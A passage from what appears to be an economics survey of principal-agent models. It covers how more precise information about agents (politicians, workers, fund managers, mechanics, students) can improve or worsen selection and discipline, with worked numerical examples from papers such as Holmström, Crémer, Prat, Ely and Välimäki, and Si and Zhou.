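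| Accuracy q | Selection | Discipline | Total if g = 0.2 | Total if g = 0.4 | Total if g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.76 | 0 | 0.308g | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.375g | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.400g | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

A small improvement in accuracy can hurt the overseer even when a large one helps. With g = 0.4, raising accuracy from 0.75 to 0.76 lowers her payoff by about 0.03, and she needs an accuracy of 0.9 to recover the loss. Beyond 0.75, bad types mimic more often as the test gets better, so discipline keeps rising. Her best accuracy is therefore 0.75 if g is below 0.375, and 1 if it is above.

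If mimicry wastes the overseer's money, as WeWork's new offices wasted its investors' money, g is negative. At g = −0.2, going from 0.75 to 0.9 lowers her payoff by 0.15 through selection and by another 0.075 through waste.

In the long relationship, a patient bad type facing an almost perfect signal mimics the good type nearly all the time while his reputation is above the overseer's cutoff. This mimicry made the signal worthless to the investor, but an employer in her position would get years of good work from a weak employee. The employer would also have less reason to remove him, so her cutoff would change.

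### Politicians who restrain themselves to win re-election

Economists who study elections have stated the conflict between the two aims most clearly. *Fiscal restraints and voter welfare* (Besley and Smart, 2007) treats elections as a way both to discipline incumbents and to sort good politicians from bad. The LSE lecture *Political Agency and Public Finance* works through the model step by step.

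A politician serves one term and can be re-elected for a second and final one. Only he knows whether a public service is cheap or expensive to provide. A good politician does what is best for voters, while a bad one wants as much public money for himself as he can get, and nothing restrains him in his final term.

Suppose a unit of the service costs 6 in cheap times and 10 in expensive times, and a good politician in expensive times buys 10 units for 100. In cheap times, a bad incumbent can buy the same 10 units for 60, spend 100 in all, and pocket 40. Voters can't tell him from a good politician facing high costs. Alternatively, he can take 150, the most he can raise in taxes, and lose the election. If he wins, he takes 150 in his second term, which is worth 120 to him today at a discount factor of 0.8. Restraint therefore brings him 40 + 120 = 160, more than the 150 he could take now. Voters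 re-elect him as long as expensive times are at least as likely as cheap ones, because a good politician is then at least as likely as a bad one to produce the result they see.

Now suppose voters have a 10% chance of learning the true cost before the election. If they learn it, they remove him, so restraint brings him only 40 + 0.9 × 120 = 148, and he takes the 150 at once instead. Better information has worsened his conduct but improved selection, because voters now recognise him and vote him out.

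This reverses the result for the pass/fail test, where precision worsened selection and improved conduct because a clearer test made mimicry more attractive. Here, information about the true cost of public services exposes a politician who is mimicking, which makes mimicry less attractive.

Voters gain from the change only if selection matters more to them than discipline. Suppose that restraint spares them a loss of 40 this term, and that a good politician is worth 60 more to them next term than an unrestrained bad one. If half of all candidates are good, replacing a bad incumbent is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 60 = 24 to them, less than the 40 they lose. They gain only if more than 83% of candidates are good. A very small chance of disclosure helps them in any case, because below one in twelve the incumbent still restrains himself and they sometimes catch him.

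According to the LSE lecture, information about candidates' past records is the only kind of transparency that always helps voters in this model. It lets them screen out bad politicians before they take office. Comparing a government's spending with its neighbour's can do harm when most politicians are bad. Bad incumbents then take more, and the voters who remove them mostly get another bad politician.

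### When good conduct makes types harder to tell apart

When a bad type mimics a good type, the gap between their results narrows. Hard work doesn't always have this effect. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2017), in *Accountability and Information in Elections*, study an incumbent who doesn't know his own ability, so he can't use effort to signal it. Voters see only a result that depends on ability, effort and luck. Effort and ability are *substitutes* if more effort narrows the gap between the results of more and less able politicians, and *complements* if it widens it.

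Extra effort can reveal more or less about a politician, depending on the task. An hour spent designing an ambitious reform achieves more for a politician who has a good relationship with the civil service, because officials will work hard to carry it out, so extra effort on the reform reveals more about politicians. An hour spent checking up on officials achieves more for a politician who has a poor relationship with them and can't rely on them to work unprompted, so extra effort on checking reveals less.

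Ashworth and colleagues prove that discipline and selection conflict if and only if effort and ability are substitutes over the relevant range of effort. If they are complements, more effort helps voters both directly and by improving selection. Mimicry in the pass/fail test is an extreme form of substitution, because effort raises a bad type's chance of passing but not a good type's.

When effort and ability are substitutes, the damage to selection can outweigh the benefit of the effort. Suppose that able politicians achieve about 10 however hard they work, while less able ones achieve 0 with minimal effort, 8 with moderate effort and 9 with high effort. Half of all politicians are able, and luck adds an error with a standard deviation of 1. If first-term effort goes from moderate to high, the average result rises from 9 to 9.5. But the gap between the two types narrows from 2 to 1, so a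 voter who judges the incumbent by his result is right 69% of the time instead of 84%. The chance of having an able politician in the second term falls from 0.671 to 0.596. Nobody makes more than minimal effort in that final term, so an able politician is worth 10 more than a less able one, and the voter loses about 0.75, which is more than the 0.5 she gained in the first term.

The change in effort in this example could come from better monitoring, higher pay in office or anything else that makes incumbents try harder. It could even happen without any change in the rules, since Ashworth and colleagues show that two societies with identical institutions can settle into different equilibria, one with hard-working politicians and one where voters select better. They also warn against judging incumbents' incentives from how demanding voters are. When incumbents work harder, voters may sensibly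 accept a lower standard, because results are then less informative about ability.

### Working to prove one's ability

So far, clearer tests have come with more effort from bad types, but greater clarity can also make people work less. In Bengt Holmström's standard model of *career concerns*, a worker has no bonus and no fixed standard to meet. He works hard today because employers will pay him tomorrow according to how able they think he is. Neither he nor they know his ability at the start. Holmström published the model in 1982, and the *Review of Economic Studies* republished it in 1999. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some mathematical errors without changing the results qualitatively.

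The worker's output is the sum of his ability, his effort and luck. In equilibrium, employers know how hard he works, so they subtract his effort from his output before judging his ability, and he fools nobody. He still works, because if he slacked, they would mistake the lower output for lower ability.

His incentive depends on how much employers revise their estimate of his ability when output rises by one unit. If V is the variance of ability and N the variance of luck, the answer is V/(V + N). With both equal to 1, an extra unit of output this year raises his pay next year by 1/2. After that year employers know him better, and V falls to 1/2. The next year's extra unit raises his pay by only 1/3, the third year's by 1/4, and the tenth year's by 1/11. So his effort fades as his ability becomes known. (These figures count only the effect on the following year's pay, but the effect on later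 pay fades too.)

Clearer information can make him work harder or less hard, depending on whether it is about his output or his ability. If employers measure output more precisely and N falls to 0.25, his first-year incentive rises from 0.5 to 0.8. It is also higher in every later year, though by the tenth the difference is under 0.01. But if an aptitude test halves V before he starts, his first-year incentive falls from 0.5 to 1/3, the same level it would reach after a year on the job without the test. Selection improves in both cases because employers know more about his ability.

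A clearer measure of performance can reduce effort if it is not the sum of ability, effort and normally distributed luck. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, derive a general rule for comparing information in this setting. The worker's incentive equals the covariance between his ability and a measure of how strongly each result indicates effort, so he works hard if the results that effort makes more likely also make him look able.

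They illustrate the problem with an exam. A university that reports only whether a student passed gives employers less information than one that reports exact grades, but its students may work harder. Suppose that 20% of students do very badly and 20% do brilliantly, whatever their effort. The other 60% finish close to the pass mark, half just above it and half just below, and effort affects only whether they pass. Employers who see exact grades put the chance that a student is talented at 0 for the lowest group, 0.48 for a narrow fail, 0.52 for a narrow pass and 1 for the highest group. For a student near the pass mark, passing therefore raises the employers' estimate by only 0.04. Employers who see only "pass" or "fail" put the chance at 0.71 for everyone who passed and 0.29 for everyone who failed, so passing raises their estimate by 0.42.

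The university's students therefore have about ten times as much reason to study for the pass/fail exam, although their employers are less able to tell who is talented. Dewatripont and colleagues point out that the usual result is the opposite when the overseer can write an explicit pay contract, because making her information less precise then only makes good incentives more expensive.

### Threats that the overseer would not carry out

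In the exam, the student worries about what employers will believe, but a manager may worry about being dismissed. *Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) shows that cheaper information about an agent's performance can weaken the agent's incentives, because it makes it harder for the overseer to commit to threats such as dismissal.

Suppose half of all managers, including potential replacements, are able. An able manager has a bad year 20% of the time if he works hard and 60% of the time if he slacks. An incompetent one has a bad year 80% of the time. An owner who expects able managers to work hard and sees only that the year was bad puts the chance that her manager is able at 0.2. She replaces him, because a new manager is able with probability 0.5. Slacking therefore raises an able manager's risk of dismissal from 20% to 60%, so he works hard if he values his job enough.

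Now suppose the owner can cheaply find out whether the manager is able. If he is, she keeps him even after a bad year, and would do so even if she learned that he had slacked, because his replacement might be incompetent. An able manager foresees this, so he slacks. The owner's selection is now perfect, whereas before she dismissed 20% of able managers and kept 20% of incompetent ones. But she has lost the able managers' effort, which may be worth more than the better selection.

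A threat of dismissal works here only because a bad result is also evidence of low ability. If the owner could bind herself to dismiss every manager after a bad year, she could investigate as much as she liked. The later *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard* (Crémer, 2009) finds that the case for keeping a distance doesn't depend on hidden effort, because cutting the flow of information can also strengthen an agent's incentive to reveal what he privately knows.

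Liu (2026), in *Motivating Careerists*, finds a similar problem with officials who both choose a policy and carry it out. An official decides whether to attempt a reform and, if so, how much effort to put into it. A bad reform always fails, and a good one succeeds with a probability equal to the official's effort. Some officials share their superior's wish for successful reform, and others prefer the status quo.

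If the superior sees whether the reform worked but not how hard the official tried, success is a sign that he shares her goals. She is then willing to keep him after a success and replace him after a failure, which gives him a strong reason to make the reform work. If she also sees his effort, a very diligent official may convince her of his loyalty and keep his job even if the reform fails through bad luck, so his job no longer depends on success. Liu finds that seeing neither effort nor outcome is always worst for the superior. Seeing both can be worse than seeing the outcome alone, but it can also be better, because an official whose effort is visible may work hard just to reach the level that convinces her.

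### Doing just enough

An agent can also slack under close observation because he knows exactly how little he needs to do. In *More monitoring can induce less effort* (Cowen and Glazer, 1996), the overseer gives a fixed reward, such as a promotion, if the share of bad reports she receives about the agent is below a set limit. When she sees everything, the agent does exactly what the standard requires. When she receives only a few reports, an agent who is slightly better than the standard can still miss the reward through bad luck, so he may work harder to be safe.

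Cowen and Glazer compare this to an exam that requires 70% to pass. If the exam has hundreds of questions, mastering 70% of the material is enough. If it has a single question, only a student who has mastered everything is sure to pass.

How a student responds depends on how hard he finds the material. Suppose passing is worth 1 to him, and the effort of mastering a share x of the material reduces his payoff by kx². On a one-question exam he passes with probability x, so he chooses the x between 0 and 1 that maximises x − kx². On a very long exam he masters either 70% of the material or none of it.

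| Student | Cost of mastering everything, k | Share mastered for one question | Share mastered for a very long exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.5 | 100% | 70% |
| Average | 0.9 | 56% | 70% |
| Weak | 2.1 | 24% | 0% |

The longer exam makes the strong student coast and the weak one give up, and only the average student works harder. A professor who cared only about effort would prefer a one-question exam for a class full of strong students.

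She could also keep the long exam and raise the pass mark to 100%. The strong and average students would then master everything, because that costs each of them less than 1. So for a professor who loses nothing by passing students, much of the problem comes from the fixed standard. Cowen and Glazer argue that an employer can lose from perfect information even when she chooses the standard herself, because a promotion costs her something and a worker who knows exactly what she requires will always earn it.

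A similar problem arises over time. A worker with a string of good reports can slack off with little risk, and one with a string of bad reports has little reason to try. Cowen and Glazer suggest that a firm might therefore want to bring in new managers regularly, since workers would have to prove themselves again. Their model leaves out the harm to selection, because a new manager knows less about which workers are able.

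### Seeing results and seeing choices

The overseer in the career-concerns models and the owner in Crémer's model get better selection but less effort. Prat describes a kind of information that damages both. A fund manager's clients may see only how much money he made, which is the consequence of his decision, or they may also see which shares he bought, which is the decision itself.

In Prat's example, the manager chooses between established "blue chip" companies and small technology firms, which are equally likely to do better. He receives a private hint about which to buy. A good manager's hint is always right when technology shares will do better, but right only half the time when blue chips will. A bad manager's hint is right half the time in both cases. Half of all managers are good. The manager doesn't know his own ability, but he wants his client to think well of it.

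If the client sees only the return, he does best to follow the hint. A good manager is then right 75% of the time and a bad one 50%, so the client gets the better portfolio with probability 5/8. After a success she puts the chance that he is good at 3/5, and after a failure at 1/3. (The 2004 version of the paper gives 2/5 after a failure, but that can't be right, because her beliefs must average one half.)

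Suppose she also sees the portfolio and expects him to follow his hint. Her belief that he is good then depends on both his choice and what happened in the market:

| His choice | Technology does better | Blue chips do better |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Blue chips | 0 | 1/2 |

Buying technology shares makes him look at least as good as buying blue chips, whatever happens. Even if his hint is to buy blue chips, there is a one-in-three chance that technology will do better. The client's average belief that he is good is then 0.33 if he follows the hint and 0.56 if he ignores it. So he ignores it, and the client was wrong to expect him to follow it. In every equilibrium, he buys the same portfolio whatever his hint. The client gets the better portfolio only half the time and learns nothing about him.

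This *conformism* arises because only good managers can spot when to buy technology shares, so a hint to buy them is a sign of ability. The manager therefore does what an able manager would probably do, instead of using what he knows. The effect disappears if ability helps more evenly, so that a good manager's hint is right at least 75% of the time when blue chips do better. The manager then follows his hint even when the client is watching, and seeing the portfolio helps her judge him. So seeing actions is harmful only when one action suggests much more ability than the other.

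Seeing consequences, on the other hand, always helps the client in this model. It improves selection and makes conformism riskier, because the client is more likely to see the portfolio fail if the manager buys the clever-looking one against his own hint. Prat shows that the more likely the client is to see the consequences, the more often she can also see the actions without making him conform. This suggests governments should publish the papers behind a decision only once people can begin to judge its effects. Sweden, for example, gives citizens no right to information about a public decision until the government has carried it out.

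Prat also cites evidence that American pension funds earned lower returns on shares than mutual funds did. Pension fund sponsors talk to their managers about strategy, whereas mutual fund investors mostly see returns, so conformism would explain the gap. But the funds differ in who invests in them and how they choose managers, so the comparison can't show that conformism is the cause.

The last table shows the direction of each effect when the overseer gets the clearer information. In the pass/fail row, accuracy rises from 0.75 to 0.9. In the politician's row, the probability of disclosure is high enough to end his restraint.

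| Agent | What the overseer values | What becomes clearer | Selection | Discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad type in the pass/fail test | Removing bad types, and conduct worth g | The test result | Worse | Better |
| Politician who hides behind high costs | Good politicians and restrained spending | The true cost of services | Better | Worse |
| Worker whose ability is unknown | Ability and effort | His output | Better | Better |
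| Worker whose ability is unknown | Ability and effort | His ability, before he starts | Better | Worse |
| Student close to the pass mark | Talent and effort | His exact grade | Better | Worse |
| Manager who fears dismissal | Ability and effort | Whether he is able, after a bad year | Better | Worse |
| Student facing a fixed standard | Effort | How much he has mastered | Not considered | Worse for strong and weak students, better for average ones |
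| Fund manager | Ability and good decisions | The return | Better | Better |
| Fund manager, when one choice looks much cleverer | Ability and good decisions | The portfolio | Worse | Worse |

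## What the agent privately knows

Most of the agents discussed so far were either good or bad, and the good ones rarely had to worry about being mistaken for bad ones. Applicants for a job or a loan differ by degree, and a good applicant may change his behaviour because of how it looks. Agents can also differ in how much risk they take and in their skill at producing impressive results. A clearer signal has different effects in each case.

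### Many types and one standard

The applicants that Si and Zhou study each have a quality θ, which only they know. Approval is worth 1 to every applicant, and effort e costs him e/θ, so a better applicant pays less for the same effort. The overseer sees only a score,

s = e + ε/ρ

where ε is luck and ρ is the precision. She gains nothing from the effort itself. Her best policy is to approve everyone whose score is above some standard.

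Their main numerical case has the same applicants as the earlier example where effort was all or nothing, but each can now choose any amount of effort. Quality θ is spread evenly from 5 to 15, and approving an applicant is worth θ − 11 to the overseer. Her benchmark payoffs are again 0 with no score and 0.8 if she could see quality directly.

Effort helps an applicant most when it brings his score close to the standard, and hardly at all when it leaves him far below. So he either makes no effort and hopes for luck, or aims a little above the standard to leave a margin for bad luck. Aiming above the standard is worthwhile only for types above some threshold. Si and Zhou show that, once precision is high enough, there is an equilibrium where this threshold is at or below 11. They call it semi-separating because every good type makes an effort, but some bad types do too. There is always another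 equilibrium, in which nobody makes an effort and the overseer rejects everyone. The results below are about the semi-separating equilibrium, which gives both sides higher payoffs on average when precision is high.

The threshold depends on who scores exactly at the standard, because the overseer must be indifferent between approving and rejecting those applicants. An applicant who makes an effort widens his safety margin until one more unit of effort would raise his chance of approval by only 1/θ, the cost of that unit to him. This increase is also the probability density of his scoring exactly at the standard. Lower-quality applicants keep thinner margins, so they are overrepresented among scores at the standard, in proportion to 1/θ.

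When the noise is almost gone, applicants who make no effort practically never score near the standard. The overseer's indifference then requires that the applicants above the threshold t, weighted by 1/θ, be worth nothing on average:

∫ from t to 15 of (θ − 11)/θ dθ = (15 − t) − 11 ln(15/t) = 0

This gives t ≈ 7.78. If only types above 9 made an effort, the integral would be positive, so applicants who narrowly failed would be worth approving on average. The overseer would then lower her standard, and more bad types would find the lower standard worth meeting. This would continue until the threshold fell to about 7.78.

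She then approves every type above 7.78, and her payoff is

∫ from 7.78 to 15 of (θ − 11)/10 dθ = (4² − 3.22²)/20 ≈ 0.28

Of 1,000 applicants, she approves about 722, including 322 unsuitable ones. She gains 800 in total from the 400 suitable ones and loses about 517 on the unsuitable ones.

In the start-up model, an almost perfect signal could be worth nothing to the overseer because every bad type could find it worthwhile to mimic the good type. Here, an applicant below 7.78 would have to spend more on mimicry than approval is worth to him, so a very precise test still screens out the worst applicants.

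### Why the overseer's payoff rises and then falls

Si and Zhou illustrate the case with two kinds of noise. For one of them, where large errors become exponentially rarer in both directions, the equilibrium conditions are easy to solve at each level of precision:

| Precision ρ | Lowest type that makes an effort | Chance of approval without effort | Chance of approval for a type of 13 | Value to the overseer |
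|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 11.0 | 10% | 76% | 0.43 |
| 0.39 | 9.8 | 8% | 80% | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 8.8 | 4% | 85% | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 8.0 | 0.8% | 90% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 0.2% | 92% | 0.30 |
| Limit | 7.8 | 0 | 100% | 0.28 |

More precise scores affect the overseer's payoff in three ways. Fewer applicants who made no effort pass by luck, and fewer who made an effort fail through bad luck. But greater precision also leads more bad types to make an effort.

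When precision doubles from 0.5 to 1, the drop in lucky passes raises the overseer's payoff by about 0.065. The drop in unlucky failures adds another 0.034, even though some of the applicants who no longer fail are bad. But applicants with types between 7.9 and 8.8 now make an effort, which lowers her payoff by 0.230. Overall, her payoff falls by 0.13.

Between 0.32 and 0.39, the two gains instead exceed the loss, adding up to about 0.08 while she loses only 0.05 from the newly active bad types. These types are just below 11, so approving one does little harm, and many are still rejected because of noise.

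At high precision, few lucky passes and unlucky failures remain, so further improvement gains the overseer very little. But when a bad type switches to making an effort, his chance of approval rises from almost zero to near certainty, and she bears nearly the full loss from approving him. Si and Zhou prove that this pattern doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. The overseer's payoff rises with precision when precision is just high enough for the semi-separating equilibrium to exist, and falls with further increases once precision is high enough. They call this fall the "pitfall of precision". It disappears if she can commit in advance to a higher standard.

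A more precise test is still better at distinguishing good applicants from very bad ones. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 1 lowers a type 6 applicant's chance of approval from 4% to 0.2%. But it raises a type 8 applicant's chance from 4% to 88%, and a type 13 applicant's only from 85% to 92%, so moderately bad applicants become much harder to tell from good ones.

As a result, when a test is less precise for one group than for another, the overseer can prefer the group she rejects more often. Suppose two groups have the same spread of quality, but the test has a precision of 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second, perhaps because of a language barrier. The overseer approves 65% of the first group and 53% of the second. Yet an applicant from the second group is worth 0.43 to her on average, compared with 0.30 for the first, so she would invite the second group if she had to choose before seeing any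 scores. Si and Zhou conclude that a disparity at one stage of selection need not reflect the pattern over the whole process.

An optimistic overseer can fall even further short of what she would get if she knew applicants' quality. Suppose she wants to approve everyone above 9 instead of 11. She would then get 1 on average by approving all applicants, and 1.8 if she knew their quality. Applicants who narrowly miss a standard are now worth approving on average, even if every type makes an effort, so she would not stick to any standard. She approves everyone, nobody makes an effort, and she gets 1 however precise the test is.

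### A reputation without a pass mark

When agents have no standard to meet, greater precision never hurts the overseer in Si and Zhou's model, and their formulas show how much it helps. Each agent has a natural score θ. He can raise his score to e, which reduces his payoff by ½(e − θ)², and his reward is the market's estimate of θ.

If quality has variance ω², the market raises its estimate by

k = ω²/(ω² + 1/ρ²)

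for each extra point of score. Inflating his score by one point more therefore gains the agent k, whatever his type, and he inflates until his marginal cost, e − θ, also equals k. With ω = 1, raising the precision from 1 to 3 increases everyone's inflation from 0.5 to 0.9 points. But the variance of the market's estimates also rises from 0.5 to 0.9, out of a possible 1, so it distinguishes the agents better than before.

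The jump from no effort to a lot of it, which makes precision harmful in the approval model, does not occur here. Si and Zhou find in simulations that both the jump and the pitfall remain if the cost of effort rises with the square of effort. They conjecture that other decisions with a few distinct outcomes would also produce such jumps.

### When the good type has something to prove

In these models, an agent tries to look good by producing results that the overseer thinks are good. A good agent may be tempted to do the wrong thing if the right thing is what a bad agent would do.

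In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) build a model where this temptation destroys all the value of the relationship. Their example is a car mechanic who serves a long series of customers. Each car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants what the customer wants, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Customers can see his past repairs, but not whether they were the right ones.

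Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to a customer, the wrong one −2, and going without a mechanic 0. A bad mechanic chooses the right repair half the time, so hiring him is worth −0.5 on average. If good mechanics are honest, she should hire a mechanic as long as the probability p that he is bad is at most 2/3.

An honest mechanic replaces half of the engines he sees, so each replacement doubles the odds that he is bad. If the probability p that he is bad starts at 0.1, five replacements in a row raise it to 0.18, 0.31, 0.47, 0.64 and then 0.78, at which point nobody would hire him.

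Now take a good mechanic who has replaced four engines in a row and sees that the fifth car needs a new engine too. If he replaces it, he gains 1 from this customer and loses all the later ones. If he does a tune-up instead, he loses 2 now but proves that he is good, because a bad mechanic never does tune-ups. He can then expect to gain 1 from each future customer. With a discount factor of δ, those customers are worth δ/(1 − δ) to him, so the tune-up is better if

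−2 + δ/(1 − δ) > 1

which means δ above 3/4. This agrees with the general threshold in the MIT lecture *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024), (u + w)/(2u + w), where u is the value of a right repair and w is the cost of a wrong one.

A patient good mechanic would therefore do a tune-up on the fifth car whatever it needed. The fifth customer expects this, and since either type would do the wrong repair half the time, she doesn't hire him. That means a fourth replacement is enough to end his business, so he faces the same temptation with the fourth car, and the fourth customer won't hire him either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier customer, back to the first. Nobody ever hires him, though there was a 90% chance that he was good and wanted to do the right repair.

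Wolitzky gives a short proof that also covers mechanics who are honest only some of the time. He considers the highest p at which anyone would still hire. Customers hire near that p only if they expect a fair amount of honesty, and with honest mechanics each engine replacement raises p by a definite amount. Just below the highest p, one more replacement would therefore end the mechanic's business, so a patient mechanic would avoid making it. The proof assumes that customers always hire a mechanic who has proved that he is good. Without this assumption, customers may sometimes hire in equilibrium, but a good mechanic's average payoff still tends to zero as he becomes very patient.

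If customers could not see the record, a good mechanic would have nothing to prove and would do the right repair. Each customer would hire the mechanic and get 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85 on average. In this example, a public record of repairs therefore leaves every customer worse off, including those whose mechanic is good.

*Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* examines a shorter record, in which customers see only the most recent repairs. A long memory still ruins the market, and a short one saves it only because customers never learn enough to change their decisions. No length in between gives them useful information without tempting the mechanic. With the numbers above, if customers see the last four repairs, their belief never rises above 0.64, so they always hire and the mechanic can be honest. If they see five, he can lose their business after a run of replacements, so he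 is tempted again.

Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) show in *When is Reputation Bad?* that the problem persists even when customers also learn whether past repairs worked, unless this information is perfectly accurate. They identify two conditions behind the result. Customers must be free to stay away, and every kind of conduct that would attract them must sometimes look like that of a bad agent. The same conditions can hold when people consult a doctor or a stockbroker.

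Some experts may be honest by habit, without thinking of their reputation. In the example, customers always hire if at least a third of mechanics are habitually honest, because the expected gain from them covers the expected loss from the rest. With fewer of them, the market can still collapse. Ely and colleagues find that when habitually honest and bad experts are both rare, the habitually honest must far outnumber the bad to keep the market from collapsing.

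The result doesn't carry over directly to the investor or the employer, who stays with the same agent for years. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses can be avoided if all parties have long-term objectives. A customer who will never return has no reason to risk a bad repair to help others learn about the mechanic, but one who expects to need him again may find the risk worthwhile.

Stephen Morris showed, in work that Wolitzky also summarises, that advisers can face the same temptation. An unbiased adviser may avoid making an honest recommendation that a biased adviser would also make. When both kinds of adviser care much more about their later influence than about the present decision, their first recommendation carries no information.

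### When the agent controls the noise

So far, the overseer's instruments have determined how noisy the signal is. But a fund manager can add noise to his own results by taking larger risks, without doing any better or worse on average. *Noisy Agents* (Espinosa and Ray, 2018) and its later version, *Too Good To Be True?* (2022), study agents who can do this.

A good agent's results have a higher average than a bad agent's, and neither can change his average. Each agent chooses how widely his results vary, subject to some minimum. The overseer sees the result but not this choice, then keeps or removes the agent.

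If both types chose the same noise, the overseer would keep every agent whose result was above a single pass mark. If she initially thinks the two types equally likely, that mark is halfway between their average results. A bad type normally falls short of it, so he would want more noise to improve his chance of passing. A good type normally clears it, so he would want as little noise as possible. The two types therefore choose different amounts of noise, and an extremely high result is now more likely to come from a bad type than from a good one. The overseer therefore keeps the agent only if his result is high but not extremely high.

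For example, suppose a bad type's results average 0 and a good type's average 2, with normally distributed noise. Both types are equally likely, and the overseer's payoffs are the same as in the pass/fail test. Solving the model for three levels of the smallest possible noise, measured by its standard deviation, gives:

| Smallest possible noise | Noise a bad type chooses | Results that keep the agent his place | Good types kept | Bad types kept | Value to the overseer | Value if bad types added no noise |
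|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.23 | 0.70 to 4.31 | 89% | 35% | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 2.04 | 1.12 to 3.14 | 95% | 23% | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.46 to 2.60 | 98% | 14% | 0.42 | 0.50 |

Gambling hurts the overseer at every level in the table. But a lower minimum helps her, unlike greater precision in the approval model. Good types use the lower minimum to make their results more consistent, so she can narrow the range she accepts. Bad types can't raise their average, so they can't produce consistent results around 2. They can only scatter their results and hope one lands in the range, which happens less often as the range narrows.

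The result depends on the overseer not seeing how much risk the agent takes. If she could see it, a bad type would have to take as much risk as a good one or reveal his type, and she could return to a single pass mark. Espinosa and Ray point out that their result holds as long as part of the risk is hidden. It also depends on the agent being unable to trim a lucky outcome to make it look ordinary.

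A strong starting reputation can restore the single pass mark, because a bad type who is likely to be kept anyway has less need to gamble. If the overseer starts out 75% sure the agent is good and would keep him whenever that probability exceeded 50%, the range of acceptable results has an upper limit only if the smallest possible noise is below about two thirds of the gap between the averages. When adding or removing noise is costly, as in the 2018 version, a single pass mark is almost never an equilibrium.

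The evidence from fund management is mixed. Espinosa and Ray cite the chief executive of Skandia Fund Management, who told the economist Hans Hvide that the firm gradually drops managers whose returns are too high or too low compared with an index. Across mutual funds, however, investors tend to put more money into funds that have done well, which looks more like a single pass mark. Espinosa and Ray say their theory allows for this if luck is large compared with differences in skill between managers, as some studies suggest. They know of no systematic test of whether investors start to leave when returns become extreme.

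An overseer who also values effort may want to add noise herself. In one extension, the agents can work to raise their averages. If the two types differ enough and she sees results without noise, she can tell them apart even when neither works, so neither does. With some noise, either type might be kept or removed, so both have a reason to work.

### When agents differ in their skill at gaming

In the reputation example without a pass mark, everyone inflated his score by the same amount, so the market could subtract it. But some students have better coaching than others, and some companies are better at presenting their accounts. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies agents who differ both in their *natural action*, meaning what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their *gaming ability*, meaning how easily they can exceed it. A high score may then come from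 a high natural action or from high gaming ability.

"Muddled Information" (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) finds that when agents have more to gain from a high score, or can manipulate it more easily, the score reveals more about their gaming ability and less about their natural action, meaning what they would do if nothing depended on the score.

A small example shows how this works. Let students' natural scores and their gaming abilities each have a variance of 1, with no connection between the two, and suppose there is no noise at all. A college raises its estimate of a student's natural score by b for each extra point he gets, and each point of that estimate is worth S to him. One more point on the exam is then worth Sb, and he inflates his score by Sb times his gaming ability. The more this inflation varies between students, the less the college should trust the score:

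b = 1/(1 + S²b²)

In this example, b is also the share of the variation in natural scores that the exam results explain. It falls from 0.5 when S is 2 to 0.2 when S is 10. The college knows how much the average student inflates his score and can subtract that, but it can't tell which students inflated theirs most.

In this example, which has no pass mark, reducing noise in the exam still helps the college, but much less than it would without gaming. Suppose the exam starts with noise of variance 1. If nobody inflated their score, removing the noise would raise the explained share from 50% to 100%. With S = 10, it rises only from about 18% to 20%.

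Frankel and Kartik also show that letting more people see the agents' actions can leave existing observers less informed. If employers start asking for the same exam score, a good result becomes worth more to students. If this raises S from 2 to 10, the college would learn less than half as much about natural ability from the score as before, even though the exam is no noisier.

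## Making precise information useful: promises and the choice of tests

In the pass/fail test, a sharper result was useless to the overseer because she decided how to respond to a fail only after seeing it. Now she commits to a rule before the bad type chooses whether to mimic. She again starts at p = 0.4, and mimicking again reduces his payoff by half the value of staying.

### A promise to be lenient

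Suppose the overseer promises to keep everyone who passes and to remove an agent who fails with probability x. Mimicry then brings the bad type an expected gain of x(2q − 1)B and a loss of 0.5B, so he stays passive as long as x is at most 0.5/(2q − 1). If he is passive, removing every agent who fails is worth q − 0.6 to her, so removing each with probability x is worth x(q − 0.6).

| Accuracy q | Highest x that deters mimicry | Value with the promise | Value without it |
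|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.80 | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.625 | 0.1875 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.510 | 0.199 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.20 | 0 |

With the promise, greater accuracy always helps the overseer. At q = 0.9 she removes failing agents with probability 0.625, the same as without a promise. Without one, she randomizes only because nearly all bad types mimic, which leaves her indifferent between removing and keeping agents who fail. The promise makes her randomize even when she would rather not, so the bad types can stay passive.

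Of 2,000 agents, 800 are bad, and 720 of those fail the test, as do 120 good agents. With the promise, the overseer removes 450 of the bad agents who fail and 75 of the good ones, for a net gain of 375, or 0.1875 per agent. Without the promise, she removed 75 of each, so her net gain was zero.

After a fail, the overseer will want to break her promise. She then believes with probability 0.86 that the agent is bad, so removing him would gain her about 0.71 on average. Among the 2,000 agents, she has promised to keep 270 bad ones and 45 good ones who failed, and removing them too would gain her another 225. At q = 1, she knows that everyone who fails is bad, but she still has to keep half of them, because if the bad types suspected that she would remove them all, they would mimic the good types and nobody would fail.

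A promised probability is also hard to check. Someone who sees the overseer remove one failing agent can't tell whether she followed the rule, so she would need a public lottery or a long record of cases to show that she did.

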